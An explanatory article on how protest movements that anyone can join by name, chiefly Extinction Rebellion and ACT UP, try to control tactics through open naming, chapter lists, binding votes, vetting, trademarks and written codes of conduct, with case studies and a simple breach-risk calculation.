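# Controlling protest tactics in decentralized movements that anyone can join by name

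## What an open name is and why tactics under it are hard to control

Some protest movements have an open name, meaning that anyone who accepts a short published list of principles may act under it without asking permission. These movements have no application form or dues, and no committee votes on newcomers. Anyone who accepts the principles may call a meeting, paint the movement's logo on a banner and block a road behind it. The principles usually include limits on tactics, most often a ban on violence, but the people who wrote those limits have few ways to make strangers follow them.

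A membership organization has more ways to control its members. The classic example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a national civil rights organization in the United States with local branches. People join it, and it can suspend a member or close a branch. This form is still common. McCarthy (2005), in *Persistence and change among nationally federated social movements*, estimated that about a quarter of local movement groups in the United States were affiliates of national ones. The political scientist David Karpf points out that such structures need staff and funding to keep going, but that they also produce members with deep commitments and a shared identity. Those ties help make internal discipline possible.

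The leaderless crowd is at the other extreme, with no principles to break and no lasting name to damage. Some militants avoid having leaders as a strategy. Joosse (2007), in *Leaderless Resistance and Ideological Inclusion*, describes "leaderless resistance" as political violence by individuals or small cells who act independently of any hierarchy or support network. A movement with an open name falls between the crowd and the membership organization. It has a text people can use to judge an act and a reputation the act can harm, but it lacks most of the means a membership organization would use to prevent the act.

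### Movements that share their names

Extinction Rebellion (XR) is the clearest case. A small group of British activists launched it in 2018 to demand faster government action on climate change through civil disobedience (openly and nonviolently breaking the law as protest, and usually accepting arrest). XR has no formal membership. Its basic unit is the chapter, a local or national group that uses the name and largely governs itself. Activists needed only to accept three demands and ten principles to start one, according to *Extinction Rebellion*, a handbook chapter by Carvalho and Gardner.

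XR grew very fast. For *Spreading rebellion?*, Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain (2022) collected the chapters listed on XR's website and dated most of them by when their Facebook pages were created. Activists created 10 chapters in October 2018 and 131 in November, after XR held its first large protest, outside the British Parliament, on 31 October. A second peak came in May 2019, just after protests in at least 34 countries and more than 1,100 arrests in London. By June 2021 XR had 1,265 chapters in 79 countries, including 420 in the United Kingdom. (The paper sometimes gives the total as 1,165, but its counts by continent add up to 1,265.) In a shorter article on the same data, Gardner and colleagues classed 79 of the chapters as national groups.

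The three sociologists infer that dramatic protest drove the growth. The timing of the first two peaks fits this explanation, but later protests, such as one in January 2020 that reached at least 27 countries, produced no comparable jump. If the sociologists are right, XR drew many of its new groups through its most disruptive tactics, faster than anyone could have trained them. The total counts registered chapters, and the data do not show which ones later went dormant. By early 2024 XR's website listed 988 groups in 89 countries, and by that May the number of British groups had dropped to 230. Carvalho and Gardner suspect that part of the worldwide decline came from XR removing inactive groups from the list.

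ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, worked in a similar way a generation earlier. Lesbian and gay activists founded it in New York in March 1987, at a meeting of 300 or more people, to fight official inaction on AIDS through direct action. According to Roth's *Anti-AIDS Activism in the 1980s and 1990s*, the network had over a hundred groups in the United States at its height. They coordinated national protests but kept their autonomy, and most had no membership lists. With no central register, estimates of the worldwide total unsurprisingly vary widely. The AIDS magazine POZ puts the peak at some 70 chapters, while Alturi's *The Activists* and Xtra's *What people got wrong—and what Sarah Schulman wants to get right* both give 148.

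Two newer campaigns concern artificial intelligence. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to press for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Activists in the San Francisco Bay Area founded Stop AI in 2024. They want a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They have used civil disobedience, including blocking the entrances to the offices of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

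### Why an open name is not a franchise

Gardner and colleagues describe the XR chapter as, among other things, a brand in a fairly literal sense. XR's website offers flags, roadblock banners and placard designs for download, and groups on different continents use the same symbols and fonts. They add that for some chapters, adopting the brand may be most of what belonging to XR involves. Roth likewise writes of an ACT UP "brand", a style of direct action that people could adapt to local circumstances. She mentions an AIDS group in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, that renamed itself ACT UP Abidjan to connect itself with that style.

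A movement that lets chapters use its name in exchange for a promise to follow some principles has given up, or never had, most of the powers a fast-food chain has over its franchises. Both let independent groups operate under a common name, and both can be harmed by what one group does, as when a franchise poisons a customer. But the chain chooses its operators and binds each of them by contract. It can inspect their kitchens, and if an operator breaks the rules, it can withdraw the licence and go to court to have the sign taken down.

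ACT UP's early groups chose not to protect the name legally, on the ideal that "anyone, anywhere" could found a chapter. In San Francisco, POZ reports, people who denied that HIV causes AIDS took over the name of a fading chapter and campaigned under it. A neighbouring group that was still doing AIDS work, ACT UP/Golden Gate, eventually changed its name to Survive AIDS to avoid confusion. In Atlanta, newcomers revived another chapter's name and turned much of their attention to animal rights. John Iversen, who co-founded the chapter in Berkeley and Oakland, called the decision not to protect the name "a serious mistake".

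The Animal Liberation Front (ALF), which dates from 1976, is an earlier and purer case, because rules alone define it. Its activists work anonymously, alone or in small groups, to free animals and to damage businesses that use them. The guidelines reproduced on SourceWatch's *Animal Liberation Front* page require them to take every precaution against harming any animal, human or otherwise. Any group of vegetarians or vegans who follow the guidelines "have the right to regard themselves as part of the ALF". In effect, nobody has to approve the use of the name, and anyone who breaks the rules loses the right to it by definition.

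The rule gave the ALF a reason to say that bombers were not part of it, but it did not stop the bombings, and outsiders did not have to accept the distinction. In the 1980s and 1990s, several ALF cells sent letter bombs and planted car bombs, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site that is hostile to the group. The ALF condemned the attacks, and the cells carried on under other names, the Justice Department and the Animal Rights Militia. The site adds that some analysts regarded the separation as public relations. A press officer for the cause told the Institute for Critical Animal Studies, in its *August 2016 Scholar-Activist Spotlight with Will Hazlitt* (2016), that the guidelines had changed over time, so somebody must have changed them, even though the network claims to have no central organization.

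### Movements with many centres

The idea that a movement can be organized without a central leader is old in social science. In the late 1960s the anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine studied several American movements and found that the most common form was segmentary, polycentric and networked, rather than bureaucratic or shapeless. Gerlach (2001) restates their account in *The Structure of Social Movements*. These movements are segmentary because they are made up of many groups that split, merge, grow and die. They are polycentric because they have several leaders, often temporary and sometimes in competition. They are networked because friendships, overlapping membership, travelling speakers, shared reading and common enemies hold the groups together.

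For Gerlach this is mostly a strength. The authorities cannot suppress the movement by removing one leader or one group. Different groups reach different kinds of people, and one group's failure need not bring down the rest, because the others can disavow it and copy groups that succeed. But his account also shows why tactics are hard to control. Nobody can make decisions that bind the whole movement, so the leaders of a particular protest may agree to end it, but they cannot stop someone else from starting another. Groups also compete for attention, and when one draws more, a rival often steps up its own activity, which Gerlach counts as an advantage.

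Gerlach's argument about failure works best when groups have different names. In the mid-1990s the radical environmental group Earth First! renounced violence as a way of disrupting logging, and other activists, notably the Earth Liberation Front, took up the case for sabotage. A newspaper reader could tell the two apart. With a single open name, the reader sees the same logo on the group that failed and on the groups that want to disavow it, so much of the protection Gerlach describes disappears. The Earth Liberation Front's own name was open, and its website told visitors that anyone could carry out sabotage under it. A shared name helps a group that wants more sabotage, but it becomes a liability when the principles attached to it forbid what some of its users want to do.

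In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay on the women's liberation movement, the American feminist and political scientist Jo Freeman (1972) argues that a group without structure cannot exist. If people do not choose a formal structure, an informal one grows out of friendships. The friends who talk between meetings end up making the decisions, and the group cannot take away power it never gave them. She thinks formal rules do not abolish such circles but give everyone else a way to challenge them.

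She applies the same reasoning to public statements. Reporters want someone to quote, so if a movement refuses to choose spokespeople, the press will choose them, and the movement cannot dismiss people it never appointed. Attacking these "stars" makes matters worse, because someone driven out of the movement no longer feels answerable to anyone in it. Freeman concludes that the less structure a movement has, the less control it has over its direction and its political actions. She proposes modest remedies, which are to delegate specific tasks to specific people by democratic procedures, hold them responsible to those who selected them, rotate the jobs, and spread information widely.

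The essay rests on her experience of one movement and includes no measurements, but later research on XR is consistent with it. Carvalho and Gardner cite work by Fotaki and Foroughi, who found that XR's claim to be leaderless hid the power that some people in it exercised. This matters for tactics because an informal circle can plan a drastic action without consulting the people whose name it will use. A central body may also fail. In the United States, XR's national organization collapsed because of factional disputes, leaving isolated local chapters that were later joined by some regional groupings.

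### Shared reputation

Outsiders judge a whole movement by what people do in its name. After ACT UP interrupted Mass at St. Patrick's Cathedral in New York in December 1989, an action that ended in 111 arrests, President George H. W. Bush called the group "outrageous", as Xtra recounts. XR faced the same problem in October 2019, when a blockade at Canning Town underground station in London drew wide condemnation. Carvalho and Gardner use the episode to illustrate a trade-off of decentralization, which lets XR stage many actions but makes controversial ones hard to avoid.

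An open name creates an incentive problem because the group that escalates chooses the tactic and gets the publicity, while the damage, in lost sympathy, police attention and departing volunteers, falls on everyone who uses the name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action brings the chapter that carries it out 1 unit of benefit in publicity and does the movement 100 units of harm in lost goodwill. If the harm spreads evenly over 1,265 chapters, the acting chapter bears 100/1,265, or about 0.08. It comes out 0.92 ahead, while the movement as a whole is 99 units worse off. If the benefit to the chapter is *b*, the total harm is *C* and there are *n* chapters, an action benefits the chapter but harms the movement whenever *b* is between *C*/*n* and *C*, a range that widens as the number of chapters grows.

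Most activists are less selfish than this suggests, and the problem does not depend on selfishness. If hundreds of groups honestly ask whether an action would help the cause, some will overestimate its value and some will underestimate it. The group that goes ahead is likely to be one of the most optimistic. The other groups share the consequences, even if they all judged the action a mistake.

Size adds a difficulty of its own, even if nearly every chapter is careful. As an illustration, suppose that each of XR's 1,265 chapters has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious breach, such as an assault or an arson that the press reports under XR's name, and that the chapters are independent of one another. The chance that a given chapter gets through the year without a breach is 0.999. The chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,265 times, or about 28%. The chance of at least one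 breach is therefore

1 − 0.999^1265 ≈ 72%.

Over five years, it is more than 99%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of chapters and for chapters ten times as reliable.

| Number of chapters | At least one breach in a year, at 0.1% per chapter | At 0.01% per chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 277 (XR's first wave, to January 2019) | 24% | 3% |
| 988 (XR in early 2024) | 63% | 9% |
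| 1,265 (XR in June 2021) | 72% | 12% |

To bring the yearly risk for 1,265 chapters below 10%, each chapter's risk would have to fall to roughly one in 12,000.

Nobody has measured the true rate, and the 0.1% only illustrates the calculation. The figure of 1,265 overstates the number of active groups because it includes dormant chapters, but a single chapter can contain several small teams that plan their own actions, and people outside every chapter can turn up with an XR flag. Chapters also aren't independent. They read the same news and copy one another, which tends to bunch breaches together, so for the same average risk there would be more quiet years and more breaches in the bad ones. Even with these corrections, a very large movement cannot count on avoiding every serious breach by being careful about whom it attracts. It has to plan for some breaches as well as try to prevent them.

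### Who is acting

What a movement can do about a breach depends on its connection to the person responsible, and four kinds of actor need separate treatment.

Office-holders are people with a role that the movement gave them and can take away, such as coordinators, paid staff, press officers and those with the passwords to the accounts. Outsiders have the best grounds for treating an act as the movement's own when an office-holder did it.

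Autonomous groups that use the name have accepted the movement's principles but make their own decisions. They include chapters and affinity groups, which are usually 5 to 15 people who know each other and plan and act together at a protest. A movement can seldom give these groups orders, but it can refuse them money, publicity or a place on its website. This separation is sometimes deliberate. According to Roth, affinity groups in ACT UP's Los Angeles chapter let people take part in disruptive protest while protecting the chapter's general meeting as an organization.

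People in the movement's open channels are harder to classify. They post in its chat groups, come to public meetings or join marches, but they hold no role and belong to no group that has agreed to anything. There can be many of them. A survey by Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, cited by Gardner and colleagues, found that 85.4% of participants in XR's London protests of April and October 2019 belonged to a local chapter, so about one in seven did not. Organizers can do little more than remove such a person from a chat group or ask them to leave a march.

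Unaffiliated actors work for the same cause but have no role in the organization and have not accepted its rules, so the movement has nothing to withdraw from them. It can say publicly that they do not represent it and, if it learns of their plans in time, warn others about them.

People move between these positions, sometimes quickly. A coordinator who resigns in anger on Monday may be an unaffiliated actor by Friday, with the same contacts, and reporters will probably still use the old title. Freeman's "stars" pose another difficulty because they hold no office but the public hears them as the movement's voice.

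## Deciding who may use the name

A movement's founders usually decide who may act under its name before they write any rules about tactics, often without much discussion. Their choice largely determines what organizers can do later when a group plans something that the rest of the movement opposes. Arrangements range from letting anyone who accepts the principles use the name to having a legal owner who can sue people who use it without a licence. Movements often combine arrangements. XR in Britain, for example, lets anyone who accepts its principles protest under its name, but its central teams choose their own members.

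| Who may use the name | Growth and speed | What the centre can stop | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who accepts the principles | Fastest, because nobody has to approve anything | Only its own help, such as money and publicity | A small group acts against nearly everyone's wishes |
| Chapters that the centre recognizes | Fast if the conditions are light | A chapter's listing and the benefits that come with it | A chapter carries on without the listing |
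| Chapters in a federation with a common decision-making meeting | Slower, since votes take days or weeks and consensus can take months | Whatever the chapters have agreed to decide together | Decisions stall, or a chapter ignores them |
| Vetted members | Limited by the time available for vetting | Entry to the group and access to its resources | People whom the group rejects act anyway |
| Licensed users of a legally protected name | Slowed by agreements and supervision | Lasting, public use by people it can identify | Disputes with allies, and little effect on one-off actions |

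### Extinction Rebellion's open name

XR's founders chose the most open arrangement. Principle 10, the last of the principles they wrote in 2018, lets any person or group act in XR's name if the action fits the principles, with "no need to ask for permission". Under the full text in Extinction Rebellion UK's *XR UK Ways of Working and Constitution*, people who take on a task for a group should seek advice but don't need anyone's consent. They are responsible for the outcome and should help to clean up if something goes wrong.

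The main attraction of this arrangement is speed. Martino (2024), a sociology student who spent five months in XR's chapter in Lille, France, argues that it lets actions happen often and in many places, even when local groups have high turnover. Quartz, a business news site, credited XR's early success partly to its way of organizing, in contrast to Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement whose crowded assemblies stalled trying to decide by consensus. This explanation is plausible, but XR differed from Occupy in many other ways, and Quartz relied mainly on an XR strategist and a podcaster who had joined the London protests.

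Martino also describes the ten principles as a shield against agents provocateurs, people who join a protest to discredit it. An act that breaks the principles is not an XR act, whoever claims it. The Animal Liberation Front relied on a similar definition, which neither stopped the bombings nor convinced every outsider. The principles also protect XR only when the breach is obvious. Arson plainly breaks XR's ban on violence and significant property damage. But most of the principles concern attitudes, such as valuing reflection and avoiding blame, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular roadblock fits them.

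### Who decides that an action did not fit

XR UK governs itself through a detailed system called the Self-Organising System. Teams called circles sit inside broader circles, and the broadest, the Hive, brings together representatives of the UK's nations and regions. Each circle has a written mandate setting out its purpose and regular tasks. It may also have a "domain", which is control of a resource or process, such as a bank account, a social media page or contact with the police. Other circles need permission to use that resource or process. A broader circle can take back a domain, change a sub-circle's mandate or dissolve the sub-circle. On paper, these powers resemble those of an ordinary organization's board.

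Extinction Rebellion UK's *XR UK Constitution* (2026), in the version the Hive adopted on 8 June 2026, binds only the Hive and the circles within it. Other groups may adopt all, some or none of it, and the nations and regions can write their own version. A circle's policies apply only to itself and its sub-circles. The constitution has a procedure for circle members who violate the principles, which can end in a vote to exclude them, but none for ruling on an action by a chapter or affinity group outside the system.

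In practice, the people who plan an action decide whether it fits the principles, because nobody else has to agree. Other activists can object, and those who run the press office, bank account or website can refuse to help or publicly disapprove. *Our Culture*, Extinction Rebellion UK's guide for newcomers, warns that people who do not keep to the principles might have to leave in extreme cases, but it does not identify who would make them leave.

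In October 2019, during two weeks of protest in London, a small affinity group announced that it would disrupt the Tube, the city's underground railway. It ignored very strong objections from other activists. Left Foot Forward's *Extinction Rebellion supporters voted overwhelmingly against tube shutdown going ahead* (2019) reported a poll of 3,754 activists on the messaging app Telegram, in which 73% opposed the action in all circumstances. The poll was not a representative sample, because people chose whether to take part, but a gathering of about 1,500 in Trafalgar Square also came out overwhelmingly against the action, according to one of the site's sources.

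According to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Today's tube action* (2019), published on the Thursday, XR's Prison Liaison Team, which supports activists who risk jail, then passed the objections on to the planners. Some planners withdrew. The others climbed onto trains at three stations that morning, and at Canning Town members of the public pulled two of them off a train roof.

After two controversial proposals earlier that year, XR had begun requiring other teams to scrutinize any "national" action before it went ahead. But the Tube group, which had formed in November 2018 according to Dazed, took no part in national decision-making, so the new procedure did not cover it. Extinction Rebellion UK admitted that very few people in XR had wanted the action and that the movement's way of organizing had let it happen anyway. It did not accuse the group of breaking the ten principles. XR had held a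 vote with a clear result, but nobody had agreed beforehand that it would be binding.

XR UK had more success that year with a plan to fly drones near Heathrow Airport, although it only managed to distance itself from the plan. XR Youth, the movement's group for young activists, staged a surprise occupation during a strategy process and demanded that XR drop the action. Those present agreed unanimously that the attempt to reach a decision had been divisive and badly run, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *(UK) XR Youth and Extinction Rebellion*.

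XR UK then declared it would neither condone nor condemn the action, and agreed terms with the planners. Under the terms XR UK published, the planners had to present the action as independent and could not use XR's offices, money, teams or personal data. They could not claim XR living expenses for time spent on the action, but could still claim for other XR work. Anyone with a coordinating role in XR had to make clear that the action was separate from XR.

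The planners went ahead under the name Heathrow Pause. Police arrested five people on suspicion of conspiracy to commit public nuisance, and the German broadcaster DW still called the group an XR offshoot. Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Statement on the Heathrow Pause Action* condemned the arrests of Heathrow Pause members and noted that they included Roger Hallam, a co-founder of XR. His involvement probably made the separation harder to believe, and XR UK had no way to make a chapter in another country stay neutral too.

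XR UK's ability to influence each action depended on what the planners needed from it. Some of the Heathrow planners had XR roles and could draw on its funds and staff, which XR UK could withhold. The Tube group needed nothing that XR UK controlled.

### Recognizing chapters

A movement can also keep a list of official chapters and set conditions for joining it. XR has such a list, but its conditions are light. A chapter removed from the list loses little more than publicity, because it can still act under Principle 10.

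Recognition matters more to a chapter when it brings something the chapter needs. According to Carvalho and Gardner, XR's international team, now called XR Global Support, supplies groups with training, funding, media help and technical infrastructure, though they found no studies of how the team works. The threat of losing that help may restrain a chapter that depends on it, but a chapter that funds its own activities has less reason to care.

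When a movement asks little of chapters before they use its name, its centre also can't be sure they understood what they accepted. An organizer in XR's German branch, who had worked on action planning and media, said in a 2023 interview that newcomers sometimes interpret the principles differently or don't know them well enough to follow them. Asked about XR's rules, he talked about respectful communication and did not mention the ten principles. He was trying to make belonging to XR somewhat more exclusive, mainly by offering more training.

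### Binding votes and chains of command

The interview comes from Monninger's (2025) *Organisationsformen in der Klimagerechtigkeitsbewegung*, which compares XR Germany with three other German climate groups. Fridays for Future organizes school strikes, Ende Gelände holds mass protests in coal-mining areas, and Letzte Generation ("Last Generation") has staged disruptive protests since late 2021. Monninger interviewed one activist from each group and read documents the groups had published. None of the four groups has formal membership, and people belong largely by considering themselves part of the group. The groups differ much more in how they make decisions and enforce rules.

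| Group | Local groups, roughly | Freedom of local groups | Written rules and values | Time for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ende Gelände | 80 | They choose whether and how to join actions | Almost none | Up to nine months |
| XR Germany | 50 | They may act as they like within the demands and principles | Ten principles and a one-page code | Two months or more |
| Fridays for Future | Over 400 | They run their own actions and vote on national decisions | Over 40 | Two to three weeks |
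| Letzte Generation | 75 | Regional teams can veto their actions | 32 | Faster than the others, with no figure given |

Fridays for Future is the closest of the four to a federation. Each local group has one vote, whatever its size. An ordinary vote lasts about ten days and needs a simple majority, while an urgent one must stay open for at least 48 hours. A local group with strong objections can veto a decision, but a 75% majority can override the veto if the groups fail to find a compromise. National bodies must follow the results.

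This system gives local groups more say than they have in the other three movements, yet Fridays for Future also has the most written rules and the most extensive enforcement. A working group monitors whether local groups keep the rules, and elected committees can impose sanctions. Local influence and central limits can evidently coexist, perhaps because people accept limits more readily when they have voted on them. Monninger links speed and unity mainly to hierarchy. Fridays for Future fits this only partly, since it has little hierarchy but still decides faster than XR or Ende Gelände, probably largely because it uses majority votes.

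An urgent vote of this kind would just about have fitted between the Tube group's announcement on Tuesday and its action on Thursday. A vote against the action could not have physically kept anyone off the trains. But if the group had belonged to a federation with binding votes, it would have had to break a decision it had promised to respect to go ahead, and XR could have told reporters so the same morning.

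Letzte Generation comes closer to a chain of command. A core group decides its strategy, and a regional team can block a local action that does not serve it. The core group grew out of the founders, and nobody elected it. As the movement expanded, activists who did not know its members personally became quicker to question their right to decide. Monninger also thinks a small, publicly named leadership is easier for the state to prosecute, although this is an inference and did not come from the interview.

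The numbers of local groups fit poorly with the idea that looser control leads to faster growth. Fridays for Future had the most rules and by far the most groups, and Letzte Generation had more groups than XR Germany despite the veto. The counts don't settle the question, because they come from the movements' websites and don't measure how active each group was, and because skipping school for a march is a smaller commitment than risking arrest.

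### Choosing members

Extinction Rebellion UK's central circles already vet their members. Under the group's constitution, a newcomer needs an invitation from the circle's coordinator, the consent of the existing members and a defined job. The stated reason is to stop meetings from filling up with people who want to comment on work they are not doing. Vetting also protects the movement's money, data and public accounts. Coordinators must stand for re-election at least every six months, which limits the damage from a bad choice.

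Extending this vetting to every local group would be hard. When XR first grew rapidly, it was only weeks old and had few experienced people who could interview newcomers. Vetting everyone would probably have forced it to turn many of them away or make them wait, and some would have lost interest. Anyone it rejected could still have acted for the cause, and could also have used the name if it was open to all.

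But vetting does offer some protection against a few determined newcomers taking over an open group whose regulars have drifted away. Neither Principle 10 nor a list of chapters addresses that danger.

### How ACT UP lost its name in San Francisco

ACT UP's San Francisco chapter began in 1987 as the AIDS Action Pledge and grew rapidly after protests at an international AIDS conference in the city in 1990. Stephen LeBlanc, a former member of the group that later broke away, wrote in the Bay Area Reporter, a local gay newspaper, that more than 300 people attended the chapter's meetings. According to POZ, some members wanted to put racism, sexism, class prejudice and homophobia at the top of the agenda because they saw these as root causes of the epidemic, while others wanted to concentrate on getting treatment to patients. In September 1990 the treatment activists left to form ACT UP/Golden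 Gate. Both groups kept the ACT UP name, and at first they worked well together.

Over the next few years, the original chapter lost members to death and exhaustion. Michael Bellefountaine and David Pasquarelli, two activists from Florida, moved to the city in December 1993 and soon joined the chapter. A former member told POZ that the pair "polished it off". In 1995, soon after both tested positive for HIV, they came across the work of Peter Duesberg, a Berkeley biologist who blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and HIV medicines. Scientists had rejected his theory, but the two men embraced it. Under their influence, the chapter campaigned against HIV drugs, HIV testing and federal spending on AIDS.

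Accounts differ on whether this was strictly a takeover. POZ describes newcomers who joined a weakened chapter and changed its direction. The Bay Area Reporter's view at the time, quoted in GayToday's *ACT UP Dissidents Emerge in San Francisco & Hollywood*, was that the original group had dissolved in 1994 and an unaffiliated collective had then taken up its name. The group itself claimed to be the largest ACT UP chapter in the country, and no national body had the authority to settle the dispute.

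The group used ACT UP's confrontational style against other people fighting AIDS. In 1995 it overturned a table at a benefit where Larry Kramer, a founder of ACT UP, was appearing. The next year its members drenched two researchers in fake blood and dumped cat litter and faeces on the director of the San Francisco AIDS Foundation. In April 2000 they stormed a forum on HIV treatment, throwing pills and shoving people. Project Inform, a treatment organization that had co-sponsored the forum, obtained temporary restraining orders. One of its staff later testified that Pasquarelli had pushed her and injured her knee.

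Bellefountaine told POZ that all this was in keeping with ACT UP's history and that only the message had changed. He had a point about some of the methods, since AIDS activists had used disruption and even property damage for years. Both sides also described themselves as nonviolent. If using ACT UP's style of protest was enough to make a group an ACT UP group, his critics had no easy way to show that he wasn't entitled to the name.

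On 29 February 2000, ACT UP/Golden Gate gave up the ACT UP name and became Survive AIDS. Michael Lauro, a member, said that the rival group thrived on confusion and that he could now tell people, "They're crazy, we're not." The rivals immediately registered two web domains under the new name and directed visitors to their own site. They considered the change a victory, and they had won the dispute over the name.

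That September, Lauro coordinated an attempt to isolate the group, as California Healthline's *SAN FRANCISCO* describes. The organizers bought full-page advertisements in the local gay press that listed five organizations and 194 individuals as supporters. They called for a boycott of the group's medical marijuana dispensary and asked city officials to protect people from harassment. The group replied that its customers already knew what it stood for, and it planned its own full-page advertisement.

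The dispensary helps explain why the group was so hard to isolate. It had about 1,300 regular customers and brought in $1.5 million, according to POZ, and members had bought an $800,000 building with a mortgage from a wealthy backer. A chapter with that much income does not need the rest of the movement's approval. Within about a year, like-minded activists had also started groups called ACT UP in Toronto, Atlanta and Hollywood. In June 2000 the four groups bought a full-page ad in Roll Call, a newspaper read in Congress, demanding an end to federal AIDS funding. A congressional aide who knew little about the dispute could easily have concluded that ACT UP itself wanted the money stopped.

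Other institutions had somewhat more success keeping the groups out of particular places. The Los Angeles Gay and Lesbian Center refused to give ACT UP/Hollywood a room, and the organizers of the 2000 international AIDS conference refused the San Francisco group a booth. LeBlanc also mentions that two people eventually went to jail in connection with threats. Neither the refusals nor the jailings required anyone to decide who the real ACT UP was.

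### Owning the name

John Iversen, the East Bay co-founder who regretted that ACT UP had never protected its name, was in effect wishing for a trademark. A trademark owner can ask a court to stop others from using the name in ways likely to confuse the public about who is behind an event, a service or an appeal for money. The owner cannot stop people from using the name to discuss or criticize the movement.

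The organizers of the Women's March, the mass protest held the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, tried to get this kind of control. That year their nonprofit, Women's March, Inc., applied to register the name as a trademark in the United States. Organizers of marches in other cities opposed the application, and the nonprofit dropped it in 2019. The attempt set the nonprofit against groups that shared its cause. Part of the problem was that it applied after other organizers had built followings under the name, and they did not want to ask permission to keep using it.

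An owner who registers a name early can still lose the rights to it by leaving local groups alone. The Freecycle Network, an American nonprofit whose local groups help people give away things they no longer want, tried to stop a group in Sunnyvale, California, from using its name. In *FreecycleSunnyvale v. Freecycle Network* (2010), a federal appeals court sided with the local group. It held that the network had abandoned its trademark rights by letting groups use the name without any real control over what they did, a practice lawyers call naked licensing. At least in the United States, this is a serious obstacle for a movement with an open name, because a trademark owner has to supervise the people who use the name and Principle 10 rules out that supervision.

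A trademark might still have helped ACT UP. The San Francisco group had a building, a website and known leaders, so a court order would have had a clear target. But someone outside the chapter would have had to own the trademark. If the chapter had registered the name, Bellefountaine and Pasquarelli might well have gained control of the trademark along with everything else, and could have used it against ACT UP/Golden Gate. National ownership would have avoided this, but it would also have given a few people power over chapters that valued their independence.

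A trademark would have been almost useless against the Tube group. XR would have had only two days to get a court order, and people willing to go to prison for stopping a train are unlikely to be deterred by a trademark claim.

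## Writing tactical rules that strangers can apply

When anyone can act under a movement's name, the people planning an action are often the only ones who check it against the rules, so the rules have to be clear without their authors there to explain them. A stranger should be able to compare a plan with the rules and reach the same conclusion as most of the movement would.

Strangers can apply a rule more easily if it depends on facts they know before they act. For example, anyone can tell whether they are carrying alcohol, but predicting whether an action will harm the cause is much harder.

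### What the rules have to settle

Almost every movement of this kind forbids violence, so most disputes are about what counts as violence. Hitting someone clearly does, but the rules also need to cover less obvious risks to people, such as a blocked emergency exit or a scuffle with a guard. Property damage divides activists more than anything else, because some consider breaking a shop window violent and others think violence can only be done to people.

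Lawbreaking and harm need separate rules, because sitting in a road may be illegal without harming anyone, and a lawful protest outside someone's home can frighten the family inside. The rules also need to cover threats and insults, partly because a threat can do harm even if nobody carries it out.

The rules should also settle whether people may hide their faces and whether they must wait for the police. In the tradition of civil disobedience, staying to accept arrest shows sincerity and helps the public tell a protester from a vandal. It can also lead to jail. In August 2026, Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organizer, was to serve 14 days after a conviction over a protest. A movement that asks strangers to accept arrest owes them support afterwards. The *Simple Participants Agreement* (2023), a sample text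 from the Australian activist training group CounterAct, has participants promise not to consider an action over until everyone is out of custody and all court cases have ended.

### How XR defines nonviolence

Extinction Rebellion (XR) calls nonviolence non-negotiable in a background document for people who want to act under its name. It took its approach from RisingUp!, the activist network that launched it. XR judges whether an action is nonviolent by how the general public perceives it. It reasons that if masked people throw bricks through windows and run away, the vast majority of the public will call it violence even if nobody gets hurt, and that activists' philosophical arguments about whether it was violent are then irrelevant.

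XR contrasts this with an earlier RisingUp! campaign against expanding Heathrow Airport. Activists walked calmly up to windows, made small cracks with a tool designed for breaking glass, and stayed to take responsibility. XR concludes that how activists carry out an action and whether they are willing to answer for it matter a great deal.

XR also rules out "significant property damage because of risks to other participants by association". This limit protects the reputation shared by everyone who uses the name. But XR declines to condemn other movements that damage property to protect themselves or nature, for example by disabling a fracking rig, or people who justly defend their families and communities by force. The rule therefore applies only to actions taken in XR's name and is separate from XR's opinion of what others do.

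The perception test stops a clever planner from arguing that an alarming act is technically nonviolent, and it can cover tactics that nobody thought of when writing the rules. But planners have to predict the public's reaction, and over-optimistic groups will predict it badly. The test also covers only whether people see an action as violent, so a deeply unpopular action that doesn't look violent can pass, as the Tube action of 2019 could have.

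XR doesn't define "significant" either. In April 2021, XR activists broke windows at Barclays bank's London headquarters, causing nearly £100,000 in damage, and waited for arrest, much as the Heathrow campaigners had. A reader could cite the Heathrow example to defend the action, or the limit on property damage to condemn it.

### From a long document to a short code

Few people read a background document on the way to a protest, so Extinction Rebellion UK asks everyone at its actions to follow a six-line Rebel Code. Under the code, participants respect everyone, including the police and government, and use no physical or verbal violence. They carry no weapons and bring no alcohol or illegal drugs. They also hold themselves accountable for their actions and take responsibility for themselves.

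An organizer can read the code aloud in half a minute, and the lines on weapons and alcohol need almost no interpretation. But the code leaves out property damage. Someone who has read only the code could honestly believe that XR allows any amount of damage as long as those responsible own up to it. The code also has no specific rules on masks, private homes or waiting for the police.

A revised version, Extinction Rebellion UK's *Rebel Agreement* (2024), adds that participants should not talk to the police unless they have training, and should protect each other's identities around the authorities. This makes good legal sense, since a nervous protester can easily incriminate a friend. Stop the Money Pipeline, an American coalition against fossil fuel financing, also tells protesters not to talk to the police.

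The additions are harder to reconcile with XR's emphasis on openness. A reader could sensibly take them to mean that people should answer for their own acts without naming anyone else, but another might conclude that everyone should wear a mask and leave before the police arrive, which is close to the behaviour XR's longer document warns against. In mid-2026 both versions were still on XR UK's website, so a newcomer could not be sure which applied. Removing the old version would be an easy improvement.

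### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI bases its rules for protesters mainly on the law. People who agree to its *Protesters Code of Conduct* promise to obey all applicable laws and to avoid physical and verbal aggression, including offensive language. They also promise to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their rights or safety, and to report breaches of the code to organizers or other authorities.

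PauseAI's policy is stricter than this protest code, which mentions neither property damage nor disruption. The policy counts property damage as violence and bars volunteers from illegal or disruptive acts, such as chaining themselves to doors or barricading gates. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, has described its protests as people standing in one place and perhaps speaking a message. A stranger could infer from the code's rule on obeying the law that breaking a window is forbidden, but might not realize that PauseAI also objects to lawful disruption.

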